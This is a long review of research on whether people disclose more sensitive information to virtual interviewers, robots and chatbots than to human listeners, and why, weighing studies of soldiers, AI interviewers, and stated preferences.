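Soldiers have a strong reason to care who reads their answers. American service members who return from a deployment fill in a health form that includes questions about post-traumatic stress, and their answers go into their military medical records. Many fear they will lose a posting or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms.

Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, tested whether people would report more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on an official form. They studied members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. Each person was asked about three core symptoms of post-traumatic stress: unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard. They answered on the official form, on an anonymous computer version of it, and aloud to the virtual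 interviewer. Two coders then judged whether each spoken answer amounted to a yes.

The 24 people with complete data reported a total of about 6 symptoms on the official form, 8 on the anonymous form and 19 to the virtual interviewer, out of a possible 72. The averages per person were 0.25, 0.33 and 0.79.

These numbers help separate the effect of anonymity from the effect of the character. If soldiers had been hiding symptoms only to protect their careers, they should have reported most of them on the anonymous form. They reported hardly any more there than on the official form, but more than twice as many to the interviewer. The interview was arguably less anonymous than the form, because the researchers recorded it on video. Lucas and colleagues conclude that rapport, the feeling of being in tune with someone, encourages disclosure beyond what anonymity alone does.

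But 24 people are far too few to show that anonymity makes no difference. The paper describes an earlier study by Warner and colleagues, in which soldiers who filled in the form anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official forms showed. That comparison may be skewed, because about half of the soldiers had volunteered for the anonymous version, and those with symptoms may have been keener to do so.

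The wording also differed. The forms asked whether an experience had been "so frightening, horrible, or upsetting" that it had left the person with symptoms in the past month. The interviewer asked people to describe any bad dreams about their experiences, or any recent times they had felt jumpy. Someone who had jumped once recently when a car backfired could truthfully answer no on the form and still mention it to the interviewer.

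Lucas and colleagues fixed this in a second study by using the interviewer's exact words on the anonymous form. The 126 service members and veterans reported an average of 1.21 symptoms in the interview and 1.05 on the form, a smaller gap than before and not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). This study is the better test of the character's effect, and it suggests that different wording accounted for a good part of the first result.

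The researchers found a much clearer effect in people who had scored below the median on a separate questionnaire about post-traumatic stress. This group reported 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form. People with higher scores reported about the same number either way. The interviewer may have drawn out symptoms that some people conceal on paper. But some of this pattern would appear even without concealment, because people who tick few boxes on one questionnaire tend to tick few on a similar one. Choosing people by their low scores therefore almost guarantees that the form will pick up fewer symptoms than the interview.

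In both studies, everyone completed the anonymous form before meeting the virtual interviewer. A veteran who ticked "no" about nightmares might have remembered one when the subject came up again. People may also reveal more when answering an open question than when ticking a box, whether a person or a machine is asking. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. A simple remedy would have been for half the participants to meet the interviewer first.

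### What a face adds

In two experiments, people opened up more to a voice alone than to a character with a face. This is the opposite of what we would expect if rapport with a character helped people do so.

*Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* (Lind et al., 2013) compared four kinds of interview in a laboratory experiment with 235 respondents. One was face to face with a human interviewer. In the second, respondents heard only a recording of that interviewer's voice, as in ACASI. In the other two, an animated character asked the questions in the same voice, with facial movements copied from the interviewer. One character moved its face more than the other.

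On most of the sensitive questions compared, people disclosed more to the voice alone than in any other interview. The animated characters lost at least part of a computer's usual advantage, even though no person was asking the questions. This suggests that people may hold back in front of a human interviewer partly because they can see a face.

The comparison is slightly biased towards the voice. Lind and colleagues looked at the ten questions on which the voice-only and face-to-face interviews had produced different answers, generally with more disclosure to the voice. If chance raised disclosure to the voice on a question, that question was more likely to be among the ten, and the voice would also tend to get more disclosure on it than the animated characters did.

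Pickard and Roster (2020), in *Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews*, found much the same with open-ended questions. They randomly assigned 158 students to a voice without a face, an animated character or a human interviewer, and asked for sensitive information. They measured disclosure by both the students' own reports and trained judges' scores, so this experiment comes closer than the 2014 one to measuring what people revealed. Students disclosed more to the voice than to the two interviewers with faces taken together. Disclosure did not differ significantly between the animated character and the human.

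This result is some evidence against the idea that people open up to a machine because it is a machine. The students presumably knew the animated character was not a person, but they told it no more than they told a human. The result doesn't contradict the 2014 experiment, in which everyone saw the same face and only the story changed. A face and a story about a hidden observer could both make people feel watched, and removing either might help people open up.

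This result is harder to reconcile with the study of soldiers, who disclosed more to a character with a face than on a form. But the form was silent and had boxes to tick, while the faceless version in the other two experiments spoke its questions. The advantage that Lucas and colleagues attribute to rapport might therefore come from hearing a question aloud and answering it freely. Asking the same soldiers the same questions in Ellie's voice, with the screen off, would help to settle this.

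Other evidence on humanlike interfaces is mixed. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode to health services research* reports that Sproull and colleagues found people presented themselves more favourably to a humanlike computer interface than to a text one, but that other researchers found little sign of this in social surveys. Gratch and colleagues mention a study in which patients who talked to a virtual human tried harder to look good over time, while patients who used a text system tried less. If that holds generally, a single laboratory interview would overstate how well characters with faces work after months of use.

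The average effect of a face may also hide large differences between people. *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents* reports that in the experiment by Lind and colleagues, some respondents liked an animated interviewer and others had the opposite reaction to the same one. These reactions were related to how willing people were to disclose. A character that puts one patient at ease could therefore make another less willing to talk.

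### When people say more to a person

Laban, George and colleagues (2020), in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, found that people disclosed more to a human than to a machine in three experiments at the University of Glasgow, with 26, 27 and 61 participants. Each participant answered questions from a man, a small humanoid robot called NAO and a Google smart speaker, in random order. Participants were told that the machines worked by themselves, but the man, who was one of the researchers, secretly operated both.

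| Average words per answer | Human | Robot | Smart speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 132 | 97 | 90 |
| Experiment 2 | 89 | 46 | 47 |
| Experiment 3 | 127 | 86 | 85 |

The differences between the human and the machines were statistically significant in the second and third experiments but not in the first. Participants also generally felt they had disclosed more to the human. They gave the robot and the speaker answers of about the same length, even though they rated the robot as more capable of feeling.

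In the 2014 experiment, people who believed that no one was watching were less afraid. The Glasgow researchers gave participants a similar reassurance, telling them that nobody would be actively listening while they talked to the machines, but those participants said less.

One likely reason is that Laban and colleagues measured how much people said, not how sensitive it was. A student asked about money might give the researcher 130 words about rent and textbook prices, then tell the robot in ten words that she has gambled away her loan. By word count, she disclosed far more to the researcher. Laban and colleagues also analysed the emotional tone of the answers, but tone doesn't show whether someone has admitted to anything.

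People can even give shorter answers on more sensitive topics. In the third experiment, they said less about their physical and mental health than about their relationships and social life. They may have had less to say about their health, or they may have been holding something back. In an experiment listed by the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, length also depended on what people were talking to. They talked for longer to an animated character that sometimes looked away from them than to one that didn't, to a still picture or to a voice alone. Lind's and Pickard's results would suggest the opposite order, but this result is about how long people talked, not what they admitted.

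The topics in Glasgow were also mostly harmless: exams, student finances, hobbies, work and how participants looked after their health. People have little to hide about such things, so removing a human listener would have removed very little fear. Courtesy still leads people to give a full answer to someone who asks a question and nods along, and they probably feel less obliged to do the same for a loudspeaker.

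Some participants may also have kept their answers short and simple so that the robot would understand them, since most had never interacted with one before. The machines also asked scripted questions and gave little sign of following the answers, whereas SimSensei was designed to encourage people with sympathy and follow-up questions. The human in Glasgow stayed silent during the answers too, but he could look interested in a way that the robot couldn't.

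The design can't separate these explanations, because the human and the machines differed in their appearance, their behaviour and what participants believed about them.

There is some direct evidence that it matters how sensitive the subject is. Medical Xpress (2021) reports a study led by Jerry Hsu in which almost 350 people considered 41 subjects they might need help with. The more embarrassing the subject, the more people preferred to discuss it with an avatar. The most embarrassing subjects included erectile dysfunction and having committed a crime. Similarly, among the students surveyed by Jorgenson and colleagues, the preference for medical staff was weakest for sexual health. But both studies measured only stated preferences.

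Among the experiments that measured what people disclosed, Pickard and Roster's is the closest to a fair test, because it asked for sensitive information and included a real human interviewer. People disclosed no more to the animated character than to the human. The everyday topics in Glasgow may explain why people said more to the researcher, but they might not have told the robot more even if the questions had been embarrassing.

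## Do people tell today's chatbots more than they tell people?

In most experiments, people told chatbots no more than they told other people, and they often wrote less. But most of these experiments asked questions that few people would be ashamed to answer, and the researchers decided who would talk to a machine. Outside these experiments, many people say they are more comfortable confiding in a chatbot than in a person.

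Ellie, the on-screen interviewer of 2014, could only choose from a fixed set of responses. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which compose a reply to whatever someone types. These more fitting replies might lead people to disclose more, or might make the chatbot seem human enough that people become guarded again.

### The same replies under two labels

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested how much the label matters. In what looked like a live chat with a stranger, students in Germany answered eight personal questions, for example about their most treasured memory, and read their partner's answer to each one. The partners' answers were in fact written beforehand, some by other students and the rest by PaLM 2, an early Google language model, writing as six invented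 students.

In the comparison of labels, some of the 334 participants were told that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which was true. Those who believed they were talking to an AI felt less close to their partner, averaging 3.72 on a nine-point scale compared with 4.17. They also wrote about 8% less, 182 words compared with 198.

But both groups' writing was about equally personal by the study's measure of self-disclosure, which was the share of words that referred to the writer, to emotions or to social life. That share was about 34% in both groups. The measure is crude, because "I love my friends and family" would score very high and "The gambling debts reached £20,000" close to zero, although most people would find the second much harder to write.

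The AI label may also have put people off for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary chatbots. Every partner began by giving a name, an age (25), a home town and a field of study. Someone who had just been told that their partner was an AI might find this silly and put less effort into their answers.

When everyone believed their partner was human, people felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to the student partners (3.85) after the personal questions. They also used slightly more personal words with the AI (34.8% compared with 33.3%), a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Kleinert and colleagues think people were returning the AI's openness, because its answers contained more personal words than the students' answers. The study used only six sets of AI answers and six sets of human ones, so a few reserved students could have produced much of the difference. It is also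 weak evidence about normal use, in which people know they are talking to an AI.

*Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) also found that people write longer answers to a partner with a human label. Twenty-two adults each talked twice to the same scripted chatbot, which the researchers introduced once as "Chatbot D12" and once as a human research assistant called Sam. Participants felt that they had disclosed more to Sam, but PsyPost reports that their answers to D12 expressed stronger emotions. It also reports that most of them suspected Sam was a chatbot, so the study shows more about the effect of introducing a partner as human than about the effect of believing it is human.

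With only 22 people, even though each talked to both versions, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of about 0.6 standard deviations. It would usually miss a smaller difference, and would find one mainly when chance had exaggerated it. The result fits what Kleinert and colleagues found about length, but it would be weak evidence on its own. It is even weaker evidence about secrets, because the questions were about work, health, social life and personal goals.

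### What people say they would tell

Asking people what they would tell a chatbot is easier than having them tell it. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation. The patient in the scenario feels disconnected from friends and family, and the last question is "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" One group imagined talking to a doctor in person. The other two saw the conversation as a smartphone chat, one with a doctor and the other with a chatbot called MindGuideBot.

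Alsaad and colleagues found that people were most willing to disclose sensitive health information to a doctor in person (an average of 4.78), less willing to disclose it to a doctor on a phone screen (4.23), and least willing to disclose it to a chatbot (3.85). People also did not feel significantly less inhibited with the chatbot.

That conclusion holds only for the doctor in person. The difference between the chatbot and the doctor on the screen was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15), and more than half of the total drop was between the doctor in person and the doctor on the screen. People who saw the doctor on the screen also tended to agree that they had chatted with a machine (an average of 5.12 out of 7, compared with 5.92 for the chatbot). They may have doubted that the doctor was real or thought the question was about the phone. Either way, the study can't separate distrust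 of machines from a dislike of typing about hallucinations to anyone.

The study is still some evidence against the popular claim. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two screen conditions runs from 0.83 points in favour of the doctor to 0.09 points in favour of the chatbot, so a large preference for the chatbot is unlikely, at least in this imagined situation.

*Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, a study of about 1,180 people, found the same order, with disclosure scores highest for a human doctor, lower for a doctor who used an AI system, and lowest for an AI system alone. The difference among these three options explained about a third of the variation in the scores.

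A third study, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), found the opposite. On average, its 1,894 participants said they would be more comfortable sharing an emotional experience with an AI chatbot than with a human partner, and more willing to do so. The effect size was 0.36, which means about 64% of them leaned towards the AI if preferences follow a bell curve.

The difference probably depends partly on who the human is. A doctor can treat the patient and has a duty of confidentiality, while a human partner in an online experiment is probably a stranger who can only listen. People could sensibly choose to confide in a doctor rather than a chatbot, but still prefer a chatbot to a stranger.

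Studies that ask people to imagine an encounter may also underestimate how well they respond to machines. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies that compared artificial partners with human ones. When people only imagined the encounter, they rated the artificial partner much lower on qualities such as rapport and empathy (effect size −0.71). When they actually interacted with it, there was no significant difference (0.08). Only five studies used imagined encounters, and the ratings did not measure disclosure. But if disclosure follows the same pattern, some people would tell a chatbot much more than they say they would.

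### AI interviewers

An AI interviewer asks questions by text or voice and bases follow-up questions on the answers. Researchers want these systems mainly because they are cheap. Since they do the same job as a human interviewer, they also allow a more direct comparison of what people tell machines and what they tell other people than an imagined consultation does.

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with a human or an AI. The students knew which kind of interviewer they had. The interviewers asked each student about a time they needed help with their studies and got it, and a time they needed help but didn't ask for it.

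| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Average questions per interview | 14 | 31 |
| Average characters per answer | 150 | 112 |
| Average characters in total | 1,968 | 3,244 |
| Students who skipped a question | 0 of 21 | 5 of 20 |

Students wrote 65% more in total to the AI than to human interviewers. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI produced each question in about 3 seconds, compared with about 39 for the human interviewers. Individual answers were longer with the human interviewers, although this difference was not statistically significant. Whether people appear to tell the AI more therefore depends on whether a researcher counts total text or text per answer. Two raters found no clear difference in how specific the answers were.

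Both versions of the interview had a skip button, and students used it 22 times, always with the AI. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, that the AI interview may have felt more like a survey, or that its many follow-up questions became repetitive. If the first explanation is right, the absence of a human makes it easier both to give a shameful answer and to give no answer at all.

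Guven's AI interviewer used a model with 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On the first day it repeated itself and produced long, irrelevant passages, so the team discarded four interviews and revised the system. The chatbots people confide in today are far more capable and might get longer answers.

Companies have also built AI interviewers that telephone people. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that called 104 members of an American survey panel. Of the 70 who picked up in the main round, 30 finished the survey and 29 hung up during the introduction, in which the system told them it was an AI. Some of the questions covered sensitive subjects, including personal finances, crime and violence.

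A human interviewer later reached 24 people who had answered at least one of the AI's questions. Six said they had been more comfortable with the AI than they would be with a human, and most of the others said they were equally comfortable. This is weak evidence that people would tell an AI caller more. Those who disliked the AI most had probably hung up, and nobody compared the answers it received with answers given to a human. Several members of the team also work for the company that built the AI. The result may also understate the preference for the AI, because some people may have been too polite to tell a human interviewer about it.

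*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review by some of the same people, says that respondents may be more forthcoming about sensitive topics in automated surveys. But most of the studies it cites for this tested older systems with fixed questions, such as the recorded voice that Kreuter and colleagues used with university graduates. Their result may not apply to a machine that converses. The review also describes a 2022 study by Rhim and colleagues in which people disclosed more to a more conversational chatbot but also tried slightly harder to look good.

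People who have tried AI interviewers generally like them. Fast Company Middle East reports that after AI interviews about French politics and what gives life meaning, half of the respondents said they would rather have an AI for a similar interview, about 15% preferred a human and about 35% didn't mind. Xavier Jaravel, one of the researchers, said people felt the AI would not judge them. But these people had just been interviewed by an AI and could only imagine the human alternative.

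Other trials show that AI interviewers work, but not whether people tell them more than they would tell a human. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), 571 people answered an AI's questions by voice or text and rated it as friendly and impartial, although they knew it was an AI. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), an experiment with 1,800 participants, a chatbot's follow-up questions produced more detailed answers than an ordinary web survey, but people enjoyed the experience slightly less. Both studies compared the AI with a questionnaire, which has no follow-up questions to clarify people's answers.

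### What the studies show together

Zhou and colleagues also pooled 21 measures from nine studies of self-disclosure. The average difference was almost zero (0.025, 95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.21), where a positive number means people disclosed more to the artificial partner. The interval rules out a difference close to the 0.62 that Weisband and Kiesler found when they compared computer forms with face-to-face interviews.

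The two figures need not conflict. Zhou and colleagues included only studies in which the artificial partner did its job about as well as the human, so both groups had a listener, which people filling in a form do not. The pooled studies also date from 2024 or earlier, and some used robots or hidden operators, so they provide little evidence about the latest chatbots.

An average of zero could also hide effects in opposite directions. If people told machines more about sex and less about their hobbies, the results of studies on the two subjects would cancel out. The nine results didn't vary significantly more than chance would explain, but with so few studies, a pattern like this would be easy to miss. *Self-disclosure to conversational AI*, a literature review by Papneja and Yadav (2025), lists five kinds of influence on disclosure: the interface, the course of the conversation, the user,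 the context, and the psychological processes that link these to disclosure. With so many influences, a single average for all chatbots may not mean much.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Who got more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinert and colleagues | Same replies, labelled AI or human | Length of answers | Human label |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Same replies, labelled AI or human | Share of personal words | No difference |
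| Warren-Smith and colleagues | Same chatbot, introduced as chatbot or human | Length of answers, self-rated disclosure | Human label |
| Laban and colleagues | Robot or smart speaker against a human | Length of answers | Human, in two of three experiments |
| Guven and colleagues | AI against human interviewer | Total text | AI |
| Guven and colleagues | AI against human interviewer | Text per answer | No clear difference |
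| Alsaad and colleagues | Imagined chatbot against doctor in person | Stated willingness | Doctor |
| Alsaad and colleagues | Imagined chatbot against doctor on a screen | Stated willingness | No clear difference |
| *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* | AI system alone against human doctor | Disclosure scores | Doctor |
| *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* | AI chatbot against human partner | Stated comfort and willingness | AI |
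| Zhou and colleagues | Artificial against human partners, nine studies | Various measures of disclosure | No difference |

### Long answers and shameful facts

Much of the conflict disappears once we separate talking at length from admitting something shameful. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher et al., 2024) summarises earlier survey research as finding that an interviewer's presence makes people more engaged but also more likely to give answers that make them look good. If so, we should expect people to give longer answers to a human and admit more to a machine. The length results in the table mostly fit the first prediction, and the old comparisons of computers with interviewers fit the second.

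The evidence for the second half is still weaker for today's chatbots. Kleinert, Warren-Smith, Guven and their colleagues asked questions that most people can answer without shame, and none counted admissions. *Digital Confessions* didn't count them either and relied on people's own ratings.

Some evidence suggests that stigma makes people more open to using chatbots. *LLMs for health* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Miles and colleagues in which people found chatbots the least acceptable source of medical advice overall, but more acceptable for stigmatised conditions than for others. It also cites work by Liu and colleagues in which people who saw more stigma in a health problem were more willing to tell a chatbot about it. So people might be more willing to consult a chatbot about a sexually transmitted infection than about a sprained ankle.

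But in the study of about 1,180 people, participants had lower disclosure scores for psychiatry than for the other medical specialties, both with the AI alone and with a doctor. A more sensitive subject evidently did not make them more willing to tell a machine. Perhaps they worried about where a psychiatric record might end up, which is a different fear from embarrassment.

*Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a survey of more than 1,100 people about sexual health chatbots, supports this distinction. Respondents were more comfortable telling a chatbot sensitive facts about their health than telling it who they were. At a clinic, patients usually have to give their name before they mention the problem. A study that counted every personal detail equally could find no difference between the clinic and the chatbot, even though people had disclosed quite different things to each.

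Researchers could test this fairly directly by repeating Kreuter's check of graduates' answers against university files. Graduates would answer questions from a language model or a human interviewer, both by text, or fill in a plain web form. If they made more true admissions to the model than to the human, but no more than on the form, the model's advantage would come from the absence of a human rather than from its conversation.

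### Being given a chatbot and choosing one

Experiments can also miss confessions that happen in ordinary life, because participants don't choose whether to talk to a machine or a person. Suppose 100 people each have a secret. Twenty would tell it only to a machine, twenty only to a person, and sixty to neither. If researchers randomly assign half of them to a chatbot and half to a human, about a fifth of each group will confess, and the researchers will correctly report no average difference. If all 100 can choose, twenty will tell a machine a secret they would not have told a person.

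In the Elon University survey, many users said they tell AI things they would not tell other people. The experiments don't contradict this, because they measure what happens on average when someone else picks the confidant, while the survey asked people who had picked one themselves.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* gives direct evidence that people who choose to share with an AI differ from those who choose a human. Across three studies, those who chose the AI thought it would judge them much less than a human would, and trusted it more to keep things confidential. Those who chose a human thought a human would be just as non-judgmental as an AI and better at confidentiality, advice and emotional support. The AI's support was better than a human's only for people who had chosen it, so an average across both groups would describe neither well.

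Shame seems to be one thing that separates them. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026) studied users of Ash, an AI mental health service. Among users who had also been in therapy, those who reported shame or stigma as a barrier to care were more likely to rate Ash as more helpful than their past therapy. Among users who had never had therapy, the study found no link between shame and how helpful they found Ash. These users had no therapist to compare it with, and may have used Ash mostly because it was available.

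In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of software that encourages healthier habits, some participants who kept a diary with an AI said they shared more than they normally would with other people. They mentioned anxiety, overwork and the death of a relative. One said they wouldn't want to bother their friends with such things. A death in the family is hardly shameful, so a study of only embarrassing admissions would have missed it. But this evidence is self-reported, and nobody checked whether the participants had already told a friend.

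## Why would someone tell a machine what they hide from people?

People seem to confide in machines mostly to avoid the consequences of telling a person, such as embarrassment or a worried relative. Chatbots are also available at three in the morning. These two explanations are easy to confuse, but they lead to different predictions.

In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures on people's own reasons. They analysed Reddit posts about AI and mental distress, then used them to write a survey for 202 American adults. All had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had wished they were dead or thought about killing themselves in the past year.

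| Reason for turning to AI | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the problem was serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
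| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

The list included more reasons about other people than about access to care, which probably raised the total for the first kind. People also don't always know why they do things. But the answers show which explanations are worth testing.

### Fear of being judged

On this account, people hide things because they expect a listener to think less of them, and they don't expect that of software. If so, the gap between what people tell a machine and what they tell a person should widen as the subject gets more shameful, and narrow as the machine seems more human. Studies of embarrassing topics and animated faces give some support to both predictions. The gap should also be widest for people who expect others to judge them harshly.

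*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* tested this last prediction. Participants recalled an emotional experience, rated how an AI and a human stranger would respond to it, and chose which they would rather tell. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, depending on the study. The more judgmental they expected the human to be compared with the AI, the more likely they were to choose the AI, even after the researchers controlled for the other qualities participants rated. Expected emotional support was the only stronger predictor.

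Much of this fear turned out to be mistaken. The researchers ignored people's choices and assigned them a partner at random. After texting with a human for five minutes, people rated human listeners as much less judgmental than they had expected (effect size 1.02). The listeners were anonymous and had been told to be supportive, so the result is weak evidence of how someone's father would react. But it suggests that some people avoid human listeners because they expect a harsher reaction than they would get.

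People can also fear judgment for talking too much, whatever the subject. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, an autistic participant said that others would judge them for how much they overshare. Even a friend who didn't mind anything this person said might get tired of listening.

### Fear of consequences

A sympathetic listener can still cause trouble. A husband may forgive his wife's gambling and then mention it at dinner in front of her parents. A kind doctor may still have a patient admitted to hospital. People may prefer to tell a machine because it will not bring the subject up with their family and cannot admit them to hospital.

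If this is the main reason, a stranger on a train should be nearly as good a confidant as a chatbot, and people should be more guarded with a machine that remembers what they say or passes it on.

One respondent to Varadarajan's survey, who looked after a husband with Alzheimer's disease, said nobody would be available to watch him if they were admitted. This fear would remain even if every doctor were non-judgmental, because it has nothing to do with shame.

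There is a little evidence on whether a chatbot's memory matters. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short review of research on conversational software, reports that people had more privacy concerns when a chatbot recalled exactly what they had said before. In another study it describes, a user of a chatbot with no memory between sessions said that it felt like writing a journal and that they didn't feel judged.

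*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* found that expected confidentiality only weakly predicted whether people chose an AI or a human listener. This doesn't count much against the explanation, because the human was a stranger who knew none of the participant's friends or relatives, so people had little to fear from either listener. Confidentiality might matter more if they were choosing between a chatbot and their sister.

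### Not wanting to be a burden

People may also keep quiet to protect the listener. If so, we would expect them to hold back from people who love them, even about things that are not shameful and even when they trust those people completely.

Not wanting to burden others was the most common reason in Varadarajan's survey (62.4%), and more people named it as their most important reason (17.8%) than any other. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted, so at least 22% of respondents didn't want to burden others but did not say they had nobody they trusted. Most respondents (71%) were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. One who was in therapy used AI to get through panic attacks because they didn't want to burden anyone.

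Not wanting to burden people explains silence towards friends and family better than silence towards therapists, who are paid to listen. A participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* valued AI for not burdening the people around them, but also said they filtered themselves less with it than they might with a therapist. They must have had another reason for filtering themselves less.

Some people probably overestimate how much of a burden they would be to others. Varadarajan and colleagues cite research by Zhao and Epley, who found that people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how inconvenient helping would be. That research was not about suicidal crises, where a friend may well find the conversation hard.

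For a suicidal person, worrying about being a burden may be part of the danger. According to one prominent theory of suicide, people are more likely to want to die if they believe others would be better off without them. Someone with that belief might think it more considerate to confide in a chatbot than in a person. Varadarajan's survey asked only about burdening or worrying another person, so it can't show how many respondents believed others would be better off without them.

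### Being there at any hour

The simplest explanation is that a machine is available when people are not. Someone who can't sleep might tell a chatbot about a miscarriage because the friend they might have told is asleep. If availability were the whole explanation, people would disclose as much to a person as to a machine when both were equally available. This prediction fits the experiments in which researchers supplied both kinds of partner and found no average difference in disclosure.

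Availability matters to users. In Varadarajan's survey, 57% said they frequently used AI to cope with acute distress as it happened, when an appointment days away is little help. The participant who filtered themselves less with AI also said they could talk to it for hours, compared with an hour every other week in therapy.

But availability can't explain why most people in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* preferred the AI, because a human was available too. It may still be part of why people confide in chatbots at home. In a related study by the same team, which did not specify that the human was a stranger, more people preferred to discuss personal matters with a human. Many people who would choose a chatbot over a stranger might therefore choose a friend over both, if one were available.

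These reasons are hard to separate in ordinary life because they all apply to a chatbot at once. In Reddit discussions, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026, *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*) found constant availability alongside anonymity, lack of judgment and not burdening a listener.

### Disclosure in return

When one person reveals something personal, the other normally does too. If people follow the same habit with machines, they should reveal more to a machine that gives information about itself.

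Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found that reciprocity and the sequence of the exchange affected whether people revealed intimate information to a computer. A second experiment suggested that intimate exchanges with a computer could also affect how consumers later behaved towards it. A computer has no secrets, so people were presumably reciprocating out of social habit, without believing that it had confided in them.

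Reciprocity can help explain why people tell a chatbot more than they tell a form. It doesn't explain well why they would tell a chatbot more than they tell another person, because a person can also confide in return, and what a person confides is true.

Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Small Talk to Rapport*, found that people disclosed less to a robot that disclosed more about itself, the opposite of what reciprocity predicts. Fifty people each spent about 17 minutes sorting pipe fittings beside an industrial robot arm that made small talk. For half of them, the robot said little about itself, disclosing something in 17% of its remarks. For the other half, it shared invented experiences, often as summaries of conversations with other people, and disclosed something in 46% of its remarks. Both groups spoke about the same number of words, so the difference was in how personal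 their remarks were.

The difference seems to be mainly in what people volunteered. It narrowed when the robot prompted them directly, and on the most natural reading of the statistical model it almost disappeared. With 50 people and a *p*-value of 0.042, the overall result could also be due to chance.

Pineda and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. Personal stories may seem odd from a machine that is plainly a tool, people may have found the stories fake, and the stories may have raised privacy worries. The third seems especially plausible. The robot repeated what it claimed other workers had told it, and one participant expected it to pass on their words too: "So I didn't say anything afterwards." People would react the same way to a human colleague who did this. The experiment may therefore show that people stop confiding in a machine that repeats what it is told, more than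 it tests reciprocity, which supports the explanation based on consequences.

### The machine heuristic

In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) define the "machine heuristic" as the rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. In their experiment, 160 people booked airline tickets through an online agent and were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one.

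People aren't ashamed of their credit card numbers, so fear of judgment can't explain this result. They more likely fear that a human agent would misuse the number. If the heuristic is at work, the effect should also depend on what people already believe about machines. According to Penn State, Sundar's university, people who did not believe in the heuristic did not distinguish between the two agents.

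The belief that machines don't gossip may be part of this shortcut, so the shortcut overlaps with the fear of consequences. Someone can reasonably conclude that a chatbot won't talk to their mother, but the shortcut can then mislead them into assuming that their words are safe. Software has no motive to steal a card number, but the people who run it might. Sundar warned that developers could exploit this trust.

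The experiment involved a single fact that people have to give somebody to buy a ticket, so it doesn't show that the same shortcut leads anyone to confess an affair.

### Feeling understood

People may also tell a machine more because its replies show that it understands them. If so, they would confide in whichever partner responds better, human or machine, and give up on a chatbot that misunderstands them.

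*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Shibuya, 2026) compared two explanations, feeling understood and feeling that nobody is judging, using a 2025 survey of 2,400 people in Japan. It counted people as feeling understood if they said the AI's thinking or logic was similar to their own. It counted them as feeling unjudged if they chose, as a reason for using AI, that they needn't worry what their partner thinks because it is not human.

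| How people saw AI | Number of people | Had consulted it about something they could not tell others |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,986 | 8.9% |
| It thinks like me | 262 | 16.8% |
| It is not human, so I needn't worry | 91 | 40.7% |
| Both | 61 | 52.5% |

The feeling that AI is not human has by far the stronger link with confiding in it, partly because reporting that feeling almost implies having confided. Someone who uses AI because they needn't worry what it thinks has probably told it something they would worry about telling a person.

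The link with similar thinking is weaker and could run in either direction. People might feel understood because they confided, since a chatbot can follow someone's reasoning more closely once they have told it a lot. Of the 289 people who had consulted AI about something they could not tell others, 176 had neither perception, so neither is necessary for confiding.

In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), an interview study, almost all participants reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathic. But some lost trust when it offered sympathy instead of help. One felt manipulated when a chatbot acknowledged their frustration and then ignored the problem that caused it.

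### What keeps people from telling a machine

Privacy is the most obvious worry. One of Pineda's participants wondered what would happen if they complained about their boss to a workplace robot and the boss could read the complaint. In the interviews about empathy, a few participants avoided voice conversations with chatbots because they thought it was too easy to get absorbed and reveal something they hadn't meant to.

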